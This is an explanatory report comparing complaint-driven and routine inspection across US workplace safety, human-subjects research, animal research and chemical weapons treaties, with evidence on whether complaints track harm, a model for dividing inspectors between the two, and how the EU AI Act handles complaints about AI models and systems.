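OSHA publishes the number of inspections by cause. "Programmed" inspections are routine and target industries with known hazards. Referrals include reports from other agencies, the media and OSHA's own inspectors.

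| Inspections by OSHA | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed | 15,844 | 17,170 | 13,962 |
| After a complaint | 8,221 | 7,509 | 6,664 |
| After a referral | 6,419 | 6,340 | 6,079 |
| After a death or catastrophe | 952 | 863 | 909 |
| Other unprogrammed | 2,785 | 2,743 | 2,659 |
| Total | 34,221 | 34,625 | 30,273 |

Complaints led to 22% of the inspections in fiscal 2025. Programmed inspections fell by 19% that year and complaint inspections by 11%, as one would expect of an agency that has lost staff but must still answer formal complaints. With fewer routine visits, employers can also more easily guess that a complaint prompted an inspection.

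Six senators protested the decline in early 2026, citing 20% fewer inspections and 42% fewer fines for severe violations in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026). Mondaq's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm* reports that those percentages compare only April to September 2025 with the same months of 2024. Over the whole fiscal year, total inspections fell by 13%. OSHA lost more than 180 inspectors between September 2024 and September 2025, and its head, David Keeling, said it aimed to fill 180 vacancies.

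A legal duty to inspect also does not ensure a thorough inspection. *OSHA Needs to Better Address Complaints and Referrals for Increased Worker Safety* (2023), an audit for the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, examines how OSHA handled complaints in fiscal 2019 and 2020. OSHA completed 62,595 complaint and referral cases in that period, or about 31,000 a year. It made 9,402 inspections in response to complaints and referrals in fiscal 2020, so most cases probably ended without a visit.

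The auditors drew 100 cases at random from three of OSHA's regions, 70 with an inspection and 30 without. OSHA had interviewed the complainant in only 38 of the 76 cases that began with a complaint, and never more than once. No policy required an interview. In 11 of the 30 cases without an inspection, the complaint or referral met OSHA's criteria for an inspection, but the file contained no clear reason for not inspecting. OSHA could not find three of the 100 files.

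Of the 70 inspections, 41 led to a citation or penalty, and the files recorded interviews in all 41. The auditors suggested that interviews might help inspectors find violations. That is plausible, but the comparison is very weak evidence for it, because only five of the 70 files recorded no interviews. OSHA said that some of those five cases did include interviews, and that in the others the site was closed or no inspection took place. The auditors also cautioned against generalising their results to all cases. OSHA generally disagreed with their recommendations, arguing that its inspectors are trained to judge when an interview is useful, but it agreed to improve its records. Michigan and California, which run their own programmes, require inspectors to interview a certain number of people.

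### Experiments on people

OHRP does not have to investigate a complaint, however well documented. Anyone can write to the office, and it will tell complainants who leave contact details whether it has opened a case and, later, how the case ended. These complainants have a right only to information, whereas an employee with reasonable grounds can require OSHA to visit.

When OHRP examines an institution, it can request almost any record of how the institution protects volunteers, including individual study files and the minutes of the institutional review board, the ethics committee that must approve most research on people before it starts. Investigators can interview scientists and board members. In a routine evaluation, they may also watch the board at work, and after a visit they hold an exit meeting to explain their initial views.

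The office has power because the institution depends on federal money. By restricting an institution's assurance, its written promise to follow the rules, OHRP can stop all HHS-funded studies on people there, including studies nobody complained about. People already enrolled can continue if stopping would harm them. According to HHS, OHRP can also recommend debarment, which excludes an institution or scientist from funding across the federal government.

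The office used this power against Johns Hopkins University in 2001. Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, had volunteered for a study of how deep breaths relax the airways. She inhaled hexamethonium, a drug that irritates the lungs, and died about a month later. OHRP sent a team to Johns Hopkins on 16 July. The team spent three days examining Roche's death and the wider system for protecting volunteers at the medical school and its affiliated institutions.

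On 19 July, the day after the visit ended, OHRP suspended almost all federally funded research on people at the university, though patients with life-threatening illnesses could stay in their trials. The office found that the ethics committee had failed to take proper precautions before approving Roche's study. To have the suspension lifted, the university had to answer the office's concerns, restructure its system for protecting volunteers and plan better training for its researchers and ethics committee, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*.

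Johns Hopkins accepted full responsibility for the death but called the order "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous". It said the suspension could endanger patients already in trials. The objection has some merit, since most of the suspended studies had no connection with hexamethonium. But OHRP had found faults in the system for approving studies, and those faults could affect any of them.

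The university sent OHRP a plan of correction on 21 July. *Focus of findings lost in media spotlight* (2001) dates the end of the suspension to the same day, while other reports put it one or two days later. Nobody can rebuild an oversight system in four days, so OHRP must have accepted promises rather than completed reforms. It then required monthly reports, and after the 31 August report it acknowledged that the school had begun to make substantive corrections. The suspension was therefore most useful for getting a plan quickly, and OHRP needed months of supervision to see whether the university carried it out.

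Both that case and a more recent suspension began with a death rather than a complaint. In 2021, OHRP learned that a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. Its investigators found failings far beyond that study, including in how the ethics board reviewed research. OHRP stopped all HHS-funded clinical research at the institute, and the National Institutes of Health then suspended its grants for research on people there. An article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society quotes Lisa Buchanan, who led OHRP's compliance division, as saying that the New York case took 60–70% of the division's time.

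An office that can manage only one investigation of that size has good reason to be selective, but complaints are rising. OHRP counted 44 complaints about research on people in fiscal 2023 and 128 in fiscal 2025. Over the same period, its active cases fell from 13 or 14 a quarter to two by the second half of fiscal 2025. The office does not publish how many complaints it upholds, so it is unclear from these totals whether it is now ignoring sound complaints or receiving more weak ones.

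Public Citizen reports that cuts in spring 2025 left OHRP with about ten people, compared with about 40 at full strength. The director, who had started only in October 2024, also lost their job. A team of ten would struggle to repeat the New York investigation while handling other work.

Routine inspections were scarce long before these cuts. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that OHRP aimed to make only three or four a year. About 1,800 US organisations operate some 2,300 review boards, so at four visits a year OHRP would need about 450 years to reach every organisation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates trials of drugs and medical devices, also inspects the boards and averaged 133 inspections a year between fiscal 2010 and 2021. At that rate, visiting every board once would take more than 17 years.

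GAO recommended that each agency assess the risks every year and decide how many inspections it needs, which neither had done. It also pointed out that nobody had measured how well review boards protect volunteers. A board can keep perfect minutes and still approve a dangerous study, so an inspection that checks only whether the board followed the rules could miss the danger.

The FDA has since changed how it chooses which boards to inspect. It found that independent boards, which are not part of the institutions conducting the research, reviewed about half of the research it regulates but accounted for less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what the FDA can manage. OHRP told GAO in December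 2025 that it was building a database to compare complaints, incident reports and funding, but that staff cuts were slowing the work. GAO still lists its recommendation to OHRP as open.

### Animal research

The US Department of Agriculture enforces the Animal Welfare Act, which covers both laboratories and the breeders that supply them. Anyone can complain to the department, anonymously if they wish, whether or not they have worked at the site. A useful complaint describes the animals, the place and the dates. The department then decides whether to send an inspector, and the complainant cannot force it to. Campaign groups cannot enforce the Act themselves, because federal courts have held that it gives private citizens no right to sue a laboratory for breaking it.

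The Act depends less on complaints than OHRP's system does, because it requires the department to inspect every research facility at least once a year. This requirement does not cover breeders. If a research facility has faults, the department must also return as often as necessary until they are corrected. Inspectors arrive unannounced and can examine the animals, buildings and records. They can confiscate a suffering animal from a breeder, but can take one from a research facility only if the facility no longer needs it for an experiment.

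The most important limit is that the Act excludes rats and mice bred for research, which make up the great majority of mammals in laboratories. The Department of Agriculture therefore has no power to act on a complaint about neglected mice, though the complaint may still concern the National Institutes of Health if federal money pays for the work.

Envigo, which bred beagles for laboratories at a site in Cumberland, Virginia, lost its entire colony after both outsiders and inspectors had examined it. In 2021, an investigator for the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) took a job there and spent about seven months recording conditions. The investigator could see inside the kennels as an employee, and PETA, which published the evidence, did not depend on Envigo for work.

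Federal inspectors visited repeatedly from July 2021 and recorded more than 60 violations within a year, over half of them in the more serious categories. They found dogs without adequate veterinary care, nursing mothers without enough food, and hundreds of puppy deaths that the company had not properly explained. PETA published its findings in November 2021, after the inspections had begun, so the publicity cannot have caused all the inspections. The inspectors' records gave the government evidence that did not depend on PETA's footage.

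The violations continued despite the citations, and in May 2022 federal agents searched the site with a warrant and began removing dogs in acute distress, eventually taking more than 400. The Department of Justice also sued Envigo, and a federal judge quickly ordered the company to improve its care. In a July settlement, Envigo agreed to give up about 4,000 beagles for adoption and stop breeding dogs at Cumberland.

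The criminal case took longer. In June 2024, one Envigo company pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Animal Welfare Act, and a related company pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Clean Water Act through its treatment of wastewater. The plea agreement was worth more than $35 million, including $22 million in fines, and required an outside monitor to check the company's compliance.

The Act's ordinary civil penalty is up to $10,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, so the plea was far more severe than a breeder would normally expect from an inspection. Prosecutors had a warrant, a judge and the power to bring criminal charges. The Department of Agriculture supplied much of the evidence, but its inspectors had been reporting violations for ten months before the dogs began to leave.

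Complainants in Wisconsin tried to bypass the authorities. Ridglan Farms, near Madison, bred beagles for research and also experimented on them. In 2017, activists entered the site and took three dogs. They faced felony charges until prosecutors dropped the case in 2024, shortly before trial. The company had not faced charges over the conditions the activists described.

A Wisconsin law lets a judge authorise a prosecution when a district attorney refuses to bring one, if a hearing shows probable cause that someone has committed a crime. Animal-welfare groups and one of the activists petitioned under this law in 2024. At the hearing, former employees described surgery on dogs without proper pain relief, including operations to remove prolapsed eye glands. In January 2025, the judge found probable cause that Ridglan had broken state laws against cruelty and ordered the appointment of a special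 prosecutor.

In October 2025 the prosecutor, the district attorney of another county, agreed not to charge Ridglan, and the company agreed to surrender its state licence to breed and sell dogs by 1 July 2026. The agreement did not require Ridglan to stop its own research. It also meant that the former employees' allegations were not tested at trial, and probable cause is a much lower standard than proof of guilt.

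The Wisconsin law gives outsiders a hearing before someone independent of the authority that declined to act, which neither OHRP nor the Department of Agriculture offers. An activist with weak evidence could use the law to harass a laboratory, but the judge must find probable cause before a case can proceed. Using the law is slower and more expensive than filing a complaint, and it can help only when the alleged conduct is a crime. A laboratory could violate federal animal care standards without breaking state criminal law.

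### Chemical weapons

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any place under another member's control. The place can be a university laboratory, a private factory or a military base, whether or not that member has declared it as a chemical site. A scientist who suspects a secret weapons programme cannot demand an inspection but can try to persuade a government to do so.

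The requesting state must identify the site, say which part of the Convention the other state may have violated and provide the information behind its suspicion. It does not have to prove a violation, because the inspection is meant to find out whether there is one. The requesting state can first ask the other state for an explanation, which the other state should provide within ten days, but this step is not required.

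The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its Director-General checks that the request contains the necessary information, and its Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all the Council's members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention:

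41 × 0.75 = 30.75, so at least 31 members must vote to stop it

The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the decision. If 25 members vote to stop the inspection and everyone else abstains, it goes ahead, so abstentions help the complainant. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, would instead require at least 30 of its 51 council members to approve an inspection. If enough friendly governments abstained, a state could block an inspection much more easily under the nuclear treaty than under the chemical one.

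The accused state must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border or airport. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival, and let them inside within 108 hours. An accused state may therefore have five days between the notice and the first look inside:

12 + 108 = 120 hours

That is enough time to shred documents or move equipment. To make this harder, the accused state has 12 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Once they reach the site, the inspectors can monitor the exits. Chemical residues are also harder to remove than files. After entering, the team has up to 84 hours to finish the inspection, unless the accused state agrees to an extension.

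The visit itself follows rules known as managed access, which are meant to let inspectors find a chemical weapon without learning anything else. The accused state can remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking for banned substances or their traces. It can also ask inspectors to choose a sample of rooms to enter instead of entering all of them. If inspectors may choose 20 of a site's 200 similar rooms, the state cannot know in advance which 20 to clean.

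If the state withholds full access to a room to protect secrets, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nobody is using the room for a banned purpose. It might let one inspector look through the door, or provide samples from the ventilation system. Inspectors can report that the access was inadequate, and the Executive Council can take this into account. AI developers have similar worries about showing regulators their models. A chemical test can confirm the absence of a nerve agent without revealing how a factory works, but no equally simple test exists for a dangerous model.

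The requesting state can ask to send an observer with the team. The accused state can refuse, but the inspectors must record the refusal. After reading their final report, the Council decides whether there was a violation and whether the requesting state abused its rights. A state that made an abusive request may have to pay part of the cost.

The OPCW's members can suspend a state's rights within the organisation, recommend joint measures against it and refer a grave case to the United Nations, but the OPCW cannot fine a government or close its laboratories. In 2021, members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, after investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. The evidence came from investigations other than challenge inspections.

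No state demanded a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, from 1997 to 2022, even though states had serious suspicions to pursue. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples taken in England but did not demand an inspection in Russia. The OPCW did make routine inspections of chemical plants, about 240 a year before the pandemic.

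A government might hold back for several reasons. Its supporting information might reveal a spy or a satellite's capabilities. The accused state could retaliate with a demand of its own. If inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the state had used the five days to hide evidence, their report would make the accusation look false. And a state that had decided to hide a weapons programme might refuse entry anyway. A United States law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security, though the Convention contains no such exception.

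The threat of an inspection may deter violations even if no inspection takes place. This effect would be hard to detect, because successful deterrence would also result in no inspections. But a power that states never use becomes less credible over time, and the OPCW's practice exercises cannot show whether a hostile government would let inspectors in.

### The four systems compared

A complainant has the most formal power under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless 31 governments object. Yet OSHA's system produces thousands of inspections a year, while there is almost no evidence of how the Convention's would work. The burden on the complainant probably explains much of the difference. An employee risks a job but can complain with a short form and ask OSHA to withhold their name, whereas a government has to accuse another government openly. To find out whether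 OSHA's inspections make workplaces safer, economists have compared injuries at inspected and uninspected sites.

| | Workplace safety (OSHA) | Research on people (OHRP) | Animal research (Department of Agriculture) | Chemical weapons (OPCW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask for an inspection | Anyone; only current employees and their representatives can require one | Anyone | Anyone | A member state |
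| What the complainant must show | For a formal complaint, specific, signed grounds to believe there is a violation or danger | Enough evidence that the alleged conduct would break the rules | No fixed standard; details of animals, place and dates help | The site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion |
| Whether the authority must act | Yes, if it finds reasonable grounds in a formal complaint | No | No, but it must inspect every research facility yearly | Yes, unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop the inspection within 12 hours |
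| What inspectors can see | Areas and equipment related to the complaint; private interviews with staff | Study records, ethics-board minutes and interviews | Animals, buildings and records | Any site, subject to managed access |
| Main sanctions | Citations, fines and repair deadlines | Required corrections; restriction of HHS-funded research; recommendation of debarment | Citations, civil penalties, suspension of a breeder's licence; courts can order more | Suspension of rights, joint measures and referral to the United Nations |
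| Counts | 6,664 complaint inspections in fiscal 2025; 41 of 70 audited inspections from 2019–2020 led to a citation or penalty | 128 complaints in fiscal 2025; two active cases at the end of that year | More than 60 violations recorded at Envigo in under a year | No challenge inspections from 1997 to 2022 |

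## What complaint-driven inspection finds and what it misses

Inspectors who follow complaints go to places that somebody has chosen to report, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. Choosing poorly matters because inspectors can visit so few places. OSHA and its state partners are responsible for about 8 million American workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

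Workplace safety has the best data on whether complaints lead inspectors to the places where harm occurs. Employers have to report serious accidents whether or not anyone has complained, so researchers can compare complaints with injuries. Nobody keeps a similar count of fabricated experiments. Findings from workplace safety should apply fairly well to a laboratory's physical hazards, such as a broken fume hood, because the people who can report the hazard are also the people it might hurt. Complaints about fabricated data are probably a less reliable guide to harm, because the people harmed seldom see the fabrication.

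### Whether complaints follow danger

*Why Complain?* (2005), by David Weil and Amanda Pyles, covers US wage and safety laws. It found little overlap between the industries with the highest complaint rates and those with the highest violation rates, according to *A Roadmap for Strategic Enforcement* (2020), a brief from Rutgers' School of Management and Labor Relations. Their companion paper, *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, reports that compliance explains only a small part of the variation in complaints between industries.

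These comparisons are between whole industries, so complaints could still lead inspectors to the worst restaurant in a city even if restaurant workers in general complain too little.

Some workers don't complain because they fear retaliation or doubt that anyone will act. Weil and Pyles also note that workers have less incentive to complain because the person who does so takes the whole risk, while everyone at the site benefits from the repair. Unions reduce the problem by explaining the complaint procedure and protecting workers who use it.

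Grittner and Johnson (2020), in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, studied smaller groups of workplaces, such as all the construction firms in one county, using OSHA records from 2001 to 2016 for agriculture, construction and manufacturing. They measured danger by counting inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers, because the law requires employers to report such accidents and OSHA to investigate them.

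On average, complaints were more common where serious accidents had been more common the year before, which supports using complaints. But as the share of Hispanic workers rose, accidents became more common and complaints less common. Many of these workers were immigrants or lived with immigrants, and feared that any contact with the government might lead to a deportation. They had some reason to fear this, because in 2005 immigration agents in Goldsboro, North Carolina, pretended to be OSHA officials, called construction workers to a compulsory safety meeting and arrested the undocumented workers who came.

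Grittner and Johnson tested whether fear was the cause by studying Secure Communities, a programme under which local police shared the fingerprints of people they arrested with immigration authorities. It began in different counties at different times between 2008 and 2013, so the researchers could compare counties before and after it started. They estimate that the programme reduced complaints by at least 18% and increased serious injuries by at least 16% in an entirely Hispanic workforce, relative to one with no Hispanic workers. Inspectors also found more violations. The effects on complaints and injuries did not appear at workplaces with a union.

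This is fairly strong evidence that employers take less care when they expect their staff to stay silent. But the loss of complaints may not explain the whole rise in injuries, because immigration enforcement may also have discouraged injured workers from claiming compensation, which would have made accidents cheaper for employers. The researchers also counted only complaints that led to an inspection, so they would have missed any that OSHA settled by letter.

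Some laboratory staff may be in a similar position. A foreign doctoral student whose visa and references depend on the head of the laboratory has a lot to lose by reporting that person.

### Why silence is weak evidence of safety

A survey can reach workers who never complain. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, asked retail and food-service workers about breaches of wage and working-time rules and found that 38% had experienced one. Of those workers, only 26.5% had complained to anyone, mostly to a manager, and 1.4% had reported the problem to a state or federal agency. Union membership was associated with an eightfold increase in complaints to the government, though workers who join unions may differ in other ways.

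In *Compliance and the Complaint Gap*, Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 980 workers at 98 large service companies in California. They warn that workers in the worst conditions are often the most afraid to use their rights.

An authority can still learn something from silence, but how much depends on how many people could have spoken. Suppose that one laboratory in five has a serious hazard that everyone working there can see, and that each person has a 1.4% chance of reporting it, the same rate as in the survey. The chance that an authority hears about the hazard is then:

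- with three people, 1 − 0.986³ = 4%
- with 100 people, 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ = 76%

The authority should start by putting the chance of a hazard at 20% in each laboratory. If it receives no reports, and safe laboratories never generate any, it should lower that estimate to about 6% for the laboratory with 100 people, but only to about 19% for the laboratory with three. Silence from three people is very weak evidence of safety, as it would be at an AI company where only three employees had seen the results of a dangerous test.

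The calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to speak up, which favors the larger laboratory. If its director has threatened everyone, silence from 100 people may be no more informative than silence from three. This supports OHRP's practice of counting a lack of incident reports as a reason for a routine evaluation.

### What inspections prevent

Inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected sites could make inspections look harmful. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by studying inspections that California's safety regulator had assigned at random. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

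Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26%. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the team had found no discernible damage to the companies' sales or credit ratings, and no effect on jobs or wages.

Inspectors visited workplaces chosen at random, so the inspections probably caused the improvement. But because all the visits were random, the study cannot show whether a visit after a complaint would have achieved more. It might, because the inspector already knows about one hazard, or it might achieve less if the inspector looks only at that hazard. The study also did not measure how much the fear of a visit had already made the uninspected workplaces safer.

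Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a federal programme in which OSHA also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection led on average to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. That implies about 27 serious injuries per workplace without an inspection:

2.4 / 0.09 = 26.7

These were dangerous places, so a visit to an ordinary office or a small laboratory would prevent far fewer injuries.

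The researchers then used machine learning to estimate what would have happened if OSHA had chosen its sites differently. If OSHA had ranked workplaces by the number of injuries an inspection would probably prevent, it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. This ranking can differ from a list of the most dangerous sites, because some employers with many injuries may not change much after a visit. Ranking workplaces by their expected number of injuries would have worked nearly as well, and that number is easier to predict.

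These gains are estimates, since OSHA did not send inspectors to the sites the model selected. Employers might also report fewer injuries if they knew a high number would bring an inspector. Such predictions also require years of injury records. A research-integrity office knows only about the fabrications somebody noticed, so it lacks a full record for each university from which to predict the next one.

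### Complaint-led and agency-chosen investigations compared

Neither experiment tested inspections prompted by complaints. *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement* (Weil, 2010) offers a more direct comparison, based on investigations by the Wage and Hour Division, the part of the US Department of Labor that enforces the minimum wage and overtime pay. It compares investigations of complaints with "directed" investigations, in which the agency itself chose the employer.

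| | After a complaint | Chosen by the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations that found no pay or record-keeping violation, 2003–2008 | 20.7% | 30.7% |
| The same figure for 2003 alone | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| The same figure for 2008 alone | 19.5% | 21.8% |
| Average unpaid wages found, in cases with any, 1998–2008 | $5,615 | $18,025 |

Investigators were more likely to find a violation after a complaint than when the agency chose the employer itself. Weil explains that in complaint cases, a worker has already decided that the problem is worth the risk of reporting, and agency staff have decided that it is worth a visit. The gap had almost closed by 2008, possibly because the agency had become better at choosing which employers to investigate.

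When investigators did find unpaid wages, the amounts were much larger in directed cases than in complaint cases. Part of the difference comes from small disputes that the agency settled by telephone, often over one worker's last pay cheque. Excluding those disputes, directed cases still averaged $4,608 more, which implies an average of about $13,400 for a complaint case.

The two advantages roughly cancel out. Weil reports that 74.2% of complaint investigations and 59.7% of directed ones found some unpaid wages, so the average investigation of each kind would have recovered:

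- after a complaint, 0.742 × $13,417 = about $10,000
- chosen by the agency, 0.597 × $18,025 = about $10,800

This calculation combines figures from different periods, and a few huge cases can distort an average, so the difference is too small to favour either method. Money recovered is also a poor measure of harm prevented, because a case counts as a success even if the employer repays its workers and then starts underpaying them again.

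Complaints were also rare compared with violations. Weil cites a conservative estimate of about 130 overtime violations for every complaint.

### The case for complaints

Complaints can reveal things that official inspectors rarely find. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied all the reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In Dyck and colleagues' 2007 working paper, employees revealed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the SEC only 6%.

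People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts and auditing, and slightly more than half afterwards. They seem to have improved when Congress gave them stronger incentives, but other people still found nearly half the cases.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it includes only frauds that came to light. If employees revealed 19% of known frauds, they may have revealed a much smaller share of all frauds, and so may everyone else. The figures also don't show how many inspectors it would have taken to find the same cases without tips. They do show that an authority that ignored employees and journalists would have lost a large source of true accusations.

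Reports inside companies provide another argument for complaints. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies, measuring how many reports employees filed, how much detail they gave and how often managers reviewed them.

*Research*, an article by Stubben and Welch on the website of NAVEX, which supplied their data, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's use of internal reporting systems was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements. A higher number of internal reports was not associated with more reports to outside authorities.

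Stubben and Welch conclude that a company with many internal reports does not necessarily have more wrongdoing, and may just have managers who listen. That seems plausible, but the study cannot establish that the reporting system prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less. Even so, an authority would be unwise to inspect the companies with the most internal reports first. That would punish them for hearing about their problems, and their managers would soon learn to discourage reports.

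### Dividing inspectors between complaints and routine visits

An authority needs both complaint-led and routine inspections, but it has to decide how many of each to make. A sensible rule is to move inspectors to whichever kind it expects to prevent more harm with one additional visit, until it expects the same from both.

The rule relies on diminishing returns. Staff should answer the most serious complaints first, so each additional complaint visit tends to address a less serious problem. Routine visits also become less useful as inspectors move from the most dangerous sites to less dangerous ones.

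Suppose an authority can make 100 visits a year and expects them to prevent the following numbers of injuries. The numbers are invented.

| | Injuries prevented by each complaint visit | Injuries prevented by each routine visit |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 visits of that kind | 5 | 3 |
| Next 20 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Next 20 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Next 20 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Last 20 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the authority made only complaint visits, it would prevent 270 injuries. If it made only routine visits, it would prevent 200. The best division is 60 complaint visits and 40 routine ones:

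20 × (5 + 4 + 2.5) + 20 × (3 + 2.5) = 230 + 110 = 340

At that point, the last visit of each kind prevents 2.5 injuries, so the authority has nothing to gain by moving an inspector.

Complaint visits still prevent more injuries on average, about 3.8 each compared with about 2.8 for routine visits. But a manager who relied on these averages and moved another 20 visits from routine inspections to complaints would prevent 30 more injuries through complaint visits and 50 fewer through routine ones. Weil's figures for the Wage and Hour Division are also averages, so the agency cannot tell from them where it should send its next investigator.

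Estimates of the harm an inspection prevents should include harm at other sites, since employers who hear about the inspection may fix their own problems. Routine visits also hide which inspections followed a report. An authority may not be free to choose inspections by how much harm they prevent. OSHA, for example, must inspect when it receives a valid formal complaint.

Weil suggests a rougher method that needs less information. An agency compares each industry's complaint rate with an independent estimate of its violations. If an industry has many violations but few complaints, investigators should treat each complaint as a reason for a thorough investigation and also visit other employers in that industry. If it has many complaints but few violations, they can settle more of the complaints with less effort.

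He also recommends using complaints to choose later targets. For example, a complaint about unpaid overtime at one hotel might lead investigators to other hotels run by the same management company. Similarly, a university that receives a sound complaint about one paper could check other papers from the same laboratory.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule requires an estimate of how much harm each visit would prevent. If nobody outside an institution can see the harm, the authority has little basis for that estimate. It may assume that routine visits are useless because it knows of no problem they would have caught. If it inspects only after complaints, it will never collect the evidence that could prove that assumption wrong.

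Random visits can provide that evidence. Imagine that inspectors visit 50 of 1,000 laboratories at random and find serious faults in five. Their best estimate is that 100 of the 1,000 have such faults, though the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 220. Even this estimate would be more useful than a count of complaints. But it would include only faults that inspectors can recognise, and inspectors who don't understand an experiment or an AI model could find nothing even after years of random visits.

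Small teams pose a different problem, because few people could complain. A report from a three-person team may be extremely valuable, because the people who made it know the work well and have taken a large risk. The authority should probably follow it up. But it might receive only one or two such reports a year, which is too few to estimate what the next visit would achieve. It also should not move inspectors elsewhere just because other small teams have not complained. It has to choose which small teams to visit routinely based on how severe an accident could be or on gaps in the institution's records.

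If a campaign group persuades 300 supporters to write about the same laboratory, the authority has 300 complaints but may have only one piece of evidence. Inspectors who ranked sites by the number of complaints would go where campaigners were best organised. They could inspect laboratories that use dogs more often than those that use less popular animals, whatever the conditions. Staff should therefore group complaints that rely on the same evidence and judge them as one.

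Inspectors should not dismiss a complaint because a group organised it. PETA's evidence came from inside Envigo's kennels, and a union may be the only reason that frightened workers complain. Inspectors should judge each additional letter by whether it adds something they can check, such as a new date, a photograph or the name of another witness.

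## The European Union's procedure for AI models

The European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to help it spot faults that inspectors without specialist knowledge would miss. The panel can warn the office about a model. The European Commission, to which the office belongs, can then demand documents, test the model, order changes and fine the company. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. No existing procedure for AI is closer to the older sequence of complaint, expert check and inspection, but a member of the public cannot start this one.

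### Complaints about systems and complaints about models

The Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained program, and a system is a product that contains one. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and OpenAI's GPT models run inside it.

Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the AI Act can complain about a system to a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products follow EU rules. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024), does not oblige it to inspect the company.

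The AI Office supervises some systems itself, mainly those whose maker also developed the underlying model, and it takes complaints about them through an online form. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains in its guidance that consumers, companies and campaign groups can use the form. They must give their names and describe what happened and in which country. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the office tells complainants if a matter is outside its remit, and with their consent it can pass the complaint to a national authority.

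The form excludes complaints under Articles 53 to 55, which set out most duties for companies that supply models. All these companies must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test these models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. Article 85 covers any breach of the Act, but it directs complaints to market surveillance authorities, and only the Commission enforces the rules on models.

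A security researcher might discover that a new model can plan break-ins at water companies and suspect that the developer never tested for this. She could not use the complaints form, however good her evidence, because the duty to test is in Article 55 of the AI Act.

If she ran a business whose product contained the model, she could complain to the AI Office that the developer had broken the rules on models. Article 89 gives this right to such businesses, known as downstream providers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks complainants to show that they qualify, give reasons and attach evidence if they can, and they must sign the form. A campaign group might qualify by releasing a simple app that uses the model, though it is unclear whether the AI Office would accept that.

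The channel covers only developers that have placed models on the EU market. A model used only in a company's own research has no downstream providers, so nobody outside the company could complain about it through this channel. The company's staff could use the AI Office's anonymous whistleblower tool.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) does not change Article 85 or Articles 89 to 94, so the same people can still complain about the same things. But a complaint about a system can now have more serious consequences for the company.

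The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. The article also covers AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. These powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can respond to a public complaint with an on-site inspection, even before it opens a formal investigation. Its officials can enter the company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, the national authority must help the officials, with the police if necessary. In countries that require a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot decide whether it is necessary.

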